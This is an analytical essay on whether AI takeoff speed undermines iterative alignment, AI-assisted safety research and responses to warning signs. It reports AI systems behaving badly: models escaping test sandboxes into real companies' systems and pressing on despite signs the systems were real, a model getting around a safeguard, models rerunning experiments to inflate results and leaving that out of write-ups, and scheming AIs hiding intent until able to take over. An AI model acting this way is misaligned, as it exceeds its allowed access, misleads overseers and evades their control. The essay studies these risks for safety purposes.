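Whether smaller steps help depends on how much easier overseeing is than evading. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, the formula gives a 50% chance of success with one step, 83% with two and 88% with four. If the overseer has no advantage, the chance falls from 1.0% with one step to 0.8% with two and 0.3% with four, because the extra steps add more opportunities to fail.

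Iterative alignment may well need small capability steps, but they aren't enough unless catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it. In Backdoor Code, the overseer started with an advantage but lost it as the models became more capable, mostly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors did not become harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers face this test with every new generation and a single failure is permanent. If each generation carries a 1% risk, the chance of keeping control for ten years is 90% with yearly generations but about 30% with monthly ones. The 30% figure is too low if monthly generations are smaller steps and therefore less risky, but even a small risk per generation can be unacceptable when generations come quickly.

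The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from fairly simple games in which models were instructed to play adversaries, and they rest on the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently. The general finding that oversight gets harder as the gap grows is more believable.

But later experiments suggest that how the judging is set up matters as well as the size of the capability gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judge either saw only the stronger model's defence of its answer or also heard from a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings. Those three included the pairing with the widest gap, in which the stronger model solved 62.5% of the problems alone and the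 judge solved 12.5%.

The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and when the judge checked its claims instead of only summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The critics were also free to give their honest view, which a misaligned system might not do.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of a strong model, while advice from a single model arguing one side didn't help. Weaker AI judges showed mixed results, and some became less accurate. The improvement in people is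 encouraging, but with only two options, 57.6% is not far above guessing and is well below the accuracy anyone would want before trusting a dangerous system.

The most favourable figures come from systems that cooperate. In one test in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a small model correctly answered 24.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions on its own, and 67.5% after two stronger models had worked through their disagreements in front of it. The second score was higher than either stronger model achieved alone.

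A smaller gap also seems to help when developers train a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements in alignment when the two models were closer in size. Oversight can work across a considerable gap if the stronger systems are honest or expose each other's mistakes. Small steps matter more when developers can't rely on either.

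### The first critical try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that trial and error can't cover the case that matters most. They write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Developers can learn from AI systems too weak to take over the world, but the first system able to take over must already be aligned, because if it isn't, nobody will be left in a position to fix it.

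Defenders of this argument say the speed of takeoff is irrelevant. In the fictional dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, the pessimist says that most AIs that seem aligned while they are weaker than humans will want to kill people once they are stronger, whether the transition takes a day or a decade. The optimist agrees that this could happen but asks why it should be likely, given that deep learning works only because models generalize beyond their training data.

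*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects criticisms of the book ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion), quotes Christiano as agreeing that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can still learn something about alignment from experiments and failures before then. This seems right. People have to get many things right the first time, including bridges and space probes, and they use what they learned from earlier and smaller attempts. How much this helps with alignment depends on how closely the first dangerous system resembles the last harmless one. A small capability step makes a close resemblance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

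One version of the argument holds even for very small capability steps. A commenter on the same post points out that AI systems might have been scheming for several generations, behaving well only because they couldn't yet win. A slightly more capable version then takes over because it can, so behaviour changes completely even though capability has risen smoothly. Another commenter compares this to the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which either held or didn't.

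This version depends much more on concealment than on step size. Small steps still help somewhat, because a system that starts scheming early does so while it is still bad at hiding it. OpenAI's long-running model, which explained what it was doing as it got around a safeguard, would have been easy to catch. But if models become good at concealment before they have much reason to use it, developers may never see them try it and fail.

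### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares had earlier given a reason to expect that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. He predicted that at some point an AI will generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in each, but that its alignment won't generalize along with its abilities. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

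The essay's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, and it gave our ancestors appetites for food and sex that served this purpose well enough. When people became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they invented contraception instead of trying to maximize the number of their descendants. Similarly, an AI trained to accept shutdown might do so in every test, but stop accepting it once the AI can reason well enough to see that shutdown would interfere with its other goals.

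Soares thinks capabilities have an advantage because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Nothing comparable pushes an AI towards any particular goal, since it can reason equally well while pursuing many different ones. Training that improves its reasoning may therefore also weaken the habits that developers gave it.

The sharp left turn depends heavily on the size of the capability step, but not on how quickly takeoff happens. Soares says it needn't involve AI systems improving themselves, so it could happen during an otherwise slow takeoff. But he expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. If an AI's ability to generalize improved gradually, its alignment would presumably start to fail gradually too, and developers could use the early failures to improve their methods. They might still not succeed, but their problem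 would be much easier than the one Soares describes.

He anticipates part of this reply. He argues that AI systems may do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, and that this would mostly create a false sense of security. He also admits that, inconveniently, people who are sceptical of his view now will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. Good test results therefore can't do much to refute his view, which also makes it difficult to find evidence for it.

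The analogy with evolution is weaker than the essay suggests. Developers can notice that an AI is developing the wrong goals and change how they train it, which had no equivalent in the natural selection of early humans. A commenter on the essay argued that any solution to alignment will take advantage of some difference between evolution and AI development, so the example of human evolution can't by itself show that solutions will fail. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, but isn't hopeful about current proposals.

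Others have argued the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has. A closely supervised system receives corrections in new situations, while an autonomous one may go far wrong before anyone notices. The reviewer ends up mostly pessimistic. If autonomy is what matters, giving a model longer tasks with less supervision could be a dangerous step even when its general ability hardly changes.

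### Whether the argument needs a discontinuity

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the idea of having only "one shot" at alignment makes sense only if existing AIs are so different from a future superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, she argues, people get more than one shot. Yudkowsky had said that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees. Without some radical discontinuity, she finds it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

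In a later LessWrong discussion, Collier withdrew the suggestion that the book relies on a classic intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She pointed to the book's fictional AI, Sable, which works out in one night how to escape and eventually take over the world. She also doubted that there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over. She thought AIs might exceed human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity by themselves, and that how people responded in that period would make a big difference.

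Collier quotes a reply from the MIRI side that a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI might provide useful information, but wouldn't give people real experience with AIs strong enough to succeed. This is true, but it doesn't show how useful people's experience with weaker AIs is. Shlegeris, another reviewer of the book, has made a similar objection.

Another defender of the book denied that Sable's story is discontinuous. In the story, earlier AIs had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and Sable is the first that is capable enough to succeed. Any story that ends in a takeover must have a first system to succeed, however gradual the progress. Sable also combines three technical advances, but this defender thought real models have improved on their predecessors through a similar number of large advances.

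Collier answered well by asking why lessons from earlier models would be useless if Sable's abilities were only a stronger version of theirs. The defenders' best reply was that a system may start to think in a way its monitors can't follow. One commenter imagined an AI that has just learned sarcasm, watched by a humourless overseer who recognises its words but misunderstands them. Another noted that an update could disrupt the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the oversight system without making the AI more capable. In a milder, real example from the book, developers trained language models to refuse certain requests in English, and users got around this by asking in Portuguese.

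These examples show that a fix can fail after a small capability step, or even without one, but not that every fix will fail or that developers won't notice in time. Yudkowsky and Soares need something like a discontinuity, or AI systems that are very good at concealment, to justify near-certainty that trial and error will fail. They can show that trial and error is risky without either, and Collier agrees that the chance of everyone dying could be unacceptably high.

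Small steps are most useful when developers respond to what they find. In a passage quoted in the discussion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Sable's developer has better monitoring tools, notices that something is wrong and stops the training run, but another company with fewer safeguards goes ahead. The first company's trial and error would have worked as intended, but it wouldn't have protected anyone from the second company's system.

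## AI help with safety research: how long the useful period must last

If people have to find and fix every flaw in AI systems themselves, they will probably fall behind in a fast takeoff. AI systems could help them keep up, because they work quickly and developers can run many copies of them. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI starts improving itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, says the companies fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

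AI systems can help with safety research only once they can do useful work and until they become too dangerous to trust with it. A fast takeoff shortens this period, but that is a problem only if it leaves too little time to finish the work.

### The window

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) calls the window a "sweet spot". In it, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to handle the danger, provided developers can get them to use that capability, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, isn't sure people will get such a window, and is even less sure it will last long.

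The second condition depends on precautions as well as on capability. With secure computer networks and good monitoring, both of which AI can help build, developers can keep using systems that would otherwise be too dangerous. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy of this kind, in which developers give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course after building a misaligned model. The useful period may also differ between kinds of safety work. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help rival developers coordinate before it can do alignment research.

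AI systems can still do safety research after the useful period ends, but by then they could take over, and people have to rely on them choosing not to. Developers therefore need to make enough progress on alignment before then to trust them.

A simple model shows how the length of the window depends on the speed of takeoff. Let $U$ be the level of capability at which AI becomes useful for safety research, $D$ the level at which it becomes too dangerous, and $r$ the rate at which capability rises. The window then lasts for $(D-U)/r$. If safety research proceeds at rate $s$ during that time, the total amount that gets done is

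$$W = s \cdot \frac{D-U}{r}$$

The model reduces capability to a single number. This simplification matters, but the model is good enough to show why some people don't worry much about calendar time.

### Why calendar speed might not matter

If AI labour makes capability rise ten times as fast, the window is a tenth as long. But if the same labour also makes safety research ten times as fast, $s$ and $r$ rise by the same factor and $W$ stays the same. On this argument, safety depends on the ratio of the two speeds and hardly at all on how many months the window lasts.

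Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar argument, and so does Karnofsky's hope that a few months of human-level AI might be enough.

Some AI help with safety research happens without anyone planning it, because safety researchers use the same coding tools as everyone else. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark writes that AI systems are now good enough at coding to speed up everyone who works on AI development.

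One optimistic calculation, from an online debate about MIRI's views, assumes AI systems that match top human experts in nearly every research field and sincerely try to do good work. A company runs enough copies, each working at 50 times human speed, to get about three million years of labour per year, and devotes a fifth of its resources to safety. In two months, safety research gets the equivalent of 10,000 top experts working for about eight years. The optimist accepts that this might not be enough if takeoff is very fast or if alignment research depends heavily on computing power. The calculation also assumes that developers have already aligned some very capable systems, which is a large part of the problem.

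Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for roughly that starting point. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence and is probably much easier, since the systems only have to match people. Developers could then use them to work on aligning a superintelligence, with people still checking the results.

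### Labour and waiting time

The argument that calendar speed doesn't matter treats research as a quantity of labour, but some research consists largely of waiting. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the window lasts two months and a developer assigns 10,000 AI researchers to safety, each working at ten times human speed. They supply about 16,700 researcher-years:

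$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times \tfrac{2}{12} \approx 16{,}700$$

Now suppose that one important question takes five experiments, each of which trains a model for three weeks. Nobody can design an experiment before seeing the result of the previous one, so the five take fifteen weeks, however many researchers work on them. In a useful period of two months, which is just under nine weeks, the researchers would finish two experiments and nearly finish the third.

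Thinking faster helps only between experiments. If human researchers needed four weeks of thought for each experiment, the whole project would take them 35 weeks. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would need 17 weeks, and those who thought a hundred times as fast would still need just over 15.

With enough computing power, the researchers could avoid some of the waiting. If each of the five experiments had only two possible results, and the researchers knew in advance what they would try after each result, they could run all 31 possible experiments at once and finish in three weeks. But this would take about six times as much computing power as running five experiments in order, and researchers can rarely plan so far ahead.

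The share of computing power that goes to safety therefore matters a lot. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips for experiments and gives safety a fifth of them. The 10,000 AI researchers do as much thinking as 100,000 people, so each person's worth of labour gets a fifth of a chip. If the researchers ran faster, each person's worth of labour would get even less. Carlsmith considers it a very serious possibility that developers will fail simply because they don't invest enough computing power, staff and money in safety.

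Capabilities researchers also have to wait for experiments. If waiting slows safety and capabilities research equally, capability rises more slowly, the useful period lasts longer, and the optimistic argument still holds. Slow experiments are a particular problem for safety only if safety research depends on them more than capabilities research does.

For some safety questions, the useful period probably has to be long. Capabilities researchers can often tell from a short training run whether a new method helps, but it takes much longer to learn whether a model stays aligned through long sessions or months of use. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI monitored it for several weeks, and faster thinking wouldn't have shortened that much. Theoretical safety research, by contrast, needs very little computing power, so fast AI labour could help it a great deal if anyone can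 tell which results are right.

Checking results also takes human time. If a person can check research in 1% of the time a person would have needed to do it, checking all 16,700 researcher-years takes 167 years of human labour, or about a thousand full-time reviewers for those two months. Carlsmith points out that AI systems could help with the checking, and that research could continue while people review it, with reviewers stepping in only if they find a problem. This would save a lot of time, but the developer would have to trust some of the AI reviewers before it had finished checking the AI researchers.

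### What AI researchers could do in 2026

In 2026 tests, AI systems were much better at improving a known score than at open-ended research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposed experiments for a set of new AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip, with at most 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

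The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing time, though that estimate has a wide range, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This result is relevant to the waiting problem because the models ran one experiment at a time. If an AI researcher had the same advantage in the example above, the fifteen weeks of experiments would take about six and a half, which would fit in the window. Models might also learn to predict results well enough to skip some experiments. On the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn tested, models had already closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

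But the tasks were unusually favourable to such progress, since the AI could quickly check its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The quality of models' final results also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 15 months.

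None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, which directly measured models' ability to invent. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training method, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

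Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out, so people had to check everything.

A misleading result is worse in safety research than in capabilities research. When a new training method doesn't work, the developer gets a disappointing model and tries something else, but it may discover that a safety method doesn't work only after deploying a dangerous system.

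In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in much the same way.

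The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000, so they weren't short of time or money. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, a longer window probably wouldn't have helped these agents much.

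Using more agents may not make up for poor judgement either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with the papers that human researchers later published. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models fell well short of human research communities, and making the groups of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. The comparison probably undervalues good ideas that no person pursued, but it suggests that 10,000 copies of a model could contribute much less than 10,000 researchers who think differently from one another.

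These weaknesses may not last, since models are improving quickly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) found that people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even in November, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work.

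### Whether AI can automate alignment research in particular

There is less direct evidence about alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wen and others in which a group of AI agents improved a method for training a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and did better than people in a limited comparison. Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one is a real alignment problem, and the result shows that AI can already help with some safety research. But the agents could measure their progress automatically, so the result fits the pattern of the other tests.

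Much of alignment research has no such score. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, which they mostly have to judge by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. Their record is much worse in fields such as philosophy and futurism, which conceptual alignment research resembles more closely.

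He hopes that automated empirical research can help with conceptual research by improving the methods for checking it. For instance, developers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can use the model to reach those results. If a checking method works there, it might also work on alignment questions that nobody can answer yet. The plan is sensible, but it requires a lot of empirical work before the conceptual work can safely begin, so the useful period must last longer than it would for either kind of work alone.

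Capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on potentially faulty human judgement to assess alignment. Carlsmith replies to this kind of worry that companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem, because they want AI to do many other jobs that are hard to evaluate. But he admits they might solve it only late in an intelligence explosion.

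Poor evaluation could also make $W$ look large when much of the research is wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gather evidence that each new generation of agents is safe and gradually take over more of the research. They argue that because some of the tasks are too hard to supervise, this could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

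### Whether help and danger arrive together

Some pessimists think there is no window, because an AI capable enough to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be capable enough to take over. If they are right, $U$ and $D$ are the same in the model, so $W$ is zero and even a very slow takeoff wouldn't make AI-assisted safety research work.

Carlsmith associates a version of this view with MIRI's leaders. At least in early 2024, they thought people should find ways to make human researchers smarter before trying to solve alignment. Some plausible arguments support the view. First-rate scientists have to plan over long periods and reflect on what they are doing, and an AI that does both might start scheming. An alignment researcher also has to think about human psychology and computer security, and knowledge of these would help an AI that tried to escape.

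Carlsmith offers several replies:

- A research field can pursue a long-term goal without each researcher having one. Developers might be able to split the work into limited tasks that don't need an AI with long-term goals or much awareness of its own situation.
- He thought it quite unlikely, as of April 2025, that existing models were scheming. If the first AI systems that can automate alignment research resemble those models, they may not scheme either.
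- Developers might detect scheming and prevent it, with help from weaker AI systems.
- As a last resort, they might get useful research even from scheming systems, if they can check the work very thoroughly and block any attempt to escape. He finds this option frightening and thinks it should be temporary.

The first reply seems the most useful because it doesn't assume that developers can read an AI's intentions. But it works best for empirical research, which people can divide into tasks and check. A long conceptual argument is much harder to split up. The second reply has become less reassuring because a system can be hard to trust even if it isn't scheming. OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions, though no one reported that it had a secret plan.

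Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control would be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts. If so, AI could help with safety research by the time it became dangerous, though not necessarily any earlier. He acknowledges that the danger could come first, since an AI could be extraordinarily good at hacking but mediocre at philosophy.

The pessimists' claim is clearly false for modest kinds of help. Current systems write code for safety researchers and run useful experiments, yet they can't take over the world. The claim remains plausible for the hardest conceptual work, which current systems can't do. So there may be a fairly long period when AI can help with some safety research but can't take over, and no such period for the rest. In that case, it matters whether the first kind of research can make the second easier or unnecessary.

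### Which fast takeoffs close the window

A discontinuous takeoff eliminates the useful period if capability jumps from below $U$ to above $D$, because no system is ever both useful and safe enough to use. This is true whether the rest of the takeoff lasts a week or a decade. But if capability jumps to a level between $U$ and $D$ and then plateaus, developers might have years of excellent AI help. So this route can work despite some discontinuities and even benefit from them.

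Under continuous progress, some intermediate amount of computing power and research effort would produce a system capable enough to help with safety research but not too dangerous to use. A careless developer could still skip that system by taking too large a capability step, so that one generation is too weak to help and the next is too dangerous to use. The developer could then go back and build something in between, but only if it recognised its mistake before the dangerous system did serious harm.

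If a takeoff is fast because AI labour has sped up all research about equally, the window is shorter but a lot of work still fits into it. Research that needs a long series of slow experiments is most at risk of not finishing. In the earlier example, the five-experiment project takes AI researchers 17 weeks, so it would not finish in a two-month window but would finish in a six-month one, and most people would still consider a six-month takeoff very fast.

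The outlook is much worse if AI speeds up capabilities research long before it can do the harder kinds of safety research. Then $r$ rises while $s$ hardly changes, and by the time AI can help with the conceptual problems, it may already be too dangerous to use. This could happen even in a continuous takeoff. The tests from 2026 give some evidence that capabilities research would speed up first, since models do best on tasks with a clear score, which are more common in capabilities research. But most of the tests measured AI research in general, so they don't show how far safety research would lag.

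## Warning signs: how much time a response takes

Iterative alignment and AI-assisted safety research mostly happen inside AI companies, where AI systems can speed up much of the work. Warning signs only help if people change their minds and then act differently. Some of those people work in legislatures and government departments, which AI can't speed up nearly as much, so relying on warning signs seems the most likely of the three routes to run out of time.

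A warning leads to a useful response only if four things happen in turn:

1. A system fails visibly, but people can recover from the failure.
2. Somebody notices the failure and makes it public.
3. People understand what it means for stronger systems.
4. Developers or governments act before much stronger systems exist.

Visible but recoverable failures come from intermediate systems, which are capable enough to do something alarming but too weak to do anything irreversible. People also have to use those systems, or at least test them hard. If a step in capability skips such systems, this route fails even in a slow takeoff, as iterative alignment does.

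Noticing and understanding a failure can take weeks or months, because people have to search the records and argue about what they show. Governments usually need longer than that to act. They have to finish before capability has risen a lot, so they need a slow takeoff, and a smooth one doesn't help if it is fast. The post *takes on takeoff* lists "less/negative time" between a warning and the end as a reason to worry about discontinuities. The time is negative if the first failure serious enough to convince people comes too late for them to do anything about it.

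### Whether weaker systems fail first

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2022 that takeoff speed decides whether alignment problems show up in weaker systems first. He used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds AGI. This mainly requires intermediate systems to exist and be widely used, though they needn't be around for decades.

In a slow takeoff, companies run into many alignment problems in products that can't cause a catastrophe, and they try to solve them for commercial reasons. People who worry about catastrophe should then look for the problems that companies won't solve by default. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so most alignment research has to come from the few people who were already worried.

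One critic agreed that problems would appear early but doubted that this would make the danger more obvious. Companies often train a system on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward it for hiding a fault as well as for not having one. Shlegeris replied that people do notice when products they use every day are slightly misaligned. His example was Facebook's news feed, which optimized for clicks in a way that made people somewhat unhappy. The critic answered that such a company changes the product until customers stop complaining and has no reason to fix problems they haven't noticed.

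### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from several companies entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These are the main dates:

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
- 30 July: Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.
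- 4 August: The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during its own testing.
- 6 August: Meta said that one of its models had entered another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).
- August: Democrats in the House of Representatives questioned two of the companies, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*.
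- 9 September: Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said it now considered its models' behaviour misaligned.
- 18 September: Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.
- 23 September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a background of calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development.
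- 8 October: AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.
- 3 November: Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

So far, Shlegeris's prediction about weaker systems seems right. The models did things nobody had authorised, but Anthropic found that in each of its four incidents a model was working alone on its assigned task. None of them tried to hide what it had done. For testing, the developers had also switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the failures appeared under conditions that ordinary customers don't have.

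Noticing the incidents took much longer than it should have. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic found the first three incidents within two days of starting a review of 141,006 test runs, which suggests that it could have found them earlier if it had looked. The review missed the January incident, so that one became public about eight months after it happened. A later scan of roughly 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

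Google's incidents took even longer to become public after the company learned of them. Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, told the developers in late July, and Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's head of security engineering said "the model acted appropriately" because it apparently detected that it was in the wrong systems and took nothing. That may be a fair account of the model's behavior, but other developers and governments could have used the information in July.

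### What the incidents meant

People also disagreed about how to interpret the failures. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, notes that Irregular attributed incidents at all four companies to the same mistake in its tests, which had left internet access open. One badly configured test environment is mostly a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four companies independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do.

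This is a useful correction, since four announcements about one fault are not four separate pieces of evidence. But the fault explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why some carried on after seeing signs that the systems were real. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the UK institute's incident also had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to be sealed, while the institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

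In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning the models from various points in the records with different evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most, usually kept going even when the clues made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should have been more careful about taking their stated beliefs at face value.

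Anthropic, which had the best access to the evidence, needed about six weeks to reach this view. It had also described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models, but those warnings hadn't led it to develop tests that would have caught the serious cases.

### What companies and lawmakers changed

Companies responded within days or weeks. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. By the end of August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had added a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused when it published the post.

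Outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic asked them to keep those tests off the internet by default, state what is off limits and monitor every run. It also added tests for the behaviours it had missed and arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Irregular has also changed its procedures. By late August, AI laboratories and security companies were reconsidering how they test advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

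Most of these changes make it harder for a model to do damage when it misbehaves. They are worth having, but they do little to reduce the next model's tendency to misbehave. Anthropic accepts this and supports coordinating the pace of development so that safety research has time to catch up.

Lawmakers have changed much less. According to its official summary, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules, and people who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

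*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had done little to restrain the industry, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. A week later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged the government to examine the failures with a view to regulation.

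By early December, the bill had not become law. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the elections had made strong AI laws much more likely, though they would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

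It's hard to tell how much of the public concern came from the incidents. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), attention surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. People were also worried about jobs and electricity bills. The AP-NORC figures show what Americans thought in October, but not what they would have thought without the incidents.

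### An eighteen-month law

Suppose a legislature takes eighteen months to turn a warning into a law, which is fairly quick for a complicated subject. If time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time) keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, they double five times while the legislature works:

$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

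If the warning came from a system that could do an eight-hour task, the law would take effect when systems could do 256-hour tasks, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. The legislature would have spent most of those eighteen months studying systems that were already out of date.

How much capability grows depends on both the length of the response and the doubling time:

| Length of response | Doubling every 12 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
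|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Eighteen months | 2.8 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

A system with a time horizon 32 times as long isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous, and the trend might not last. A well-written law could also cover systems that didn't exist when lawmakers drafted it. Even so, in a six-month takeoff, a company that can change its practices within a month still has time to respond, while a law that takes eighteen months to pass arrives a year too late. Delays before drafting begins also matter. At the 2026 rate, time horizons grew four- to fivefold in the eight months before Anthropic's January incident became public.

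Lawmakers can reduce the problem by imposing a pause before the detailed rules are written. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the new agency would write its rules during the pause, so capability would not keep rising in the meantime, but lawmakers would still have to pass the bill first.

Companies can't always substitute for governments either, because if only the most careful developer responds to a warning by slowing down, a less careful one may take the lead.

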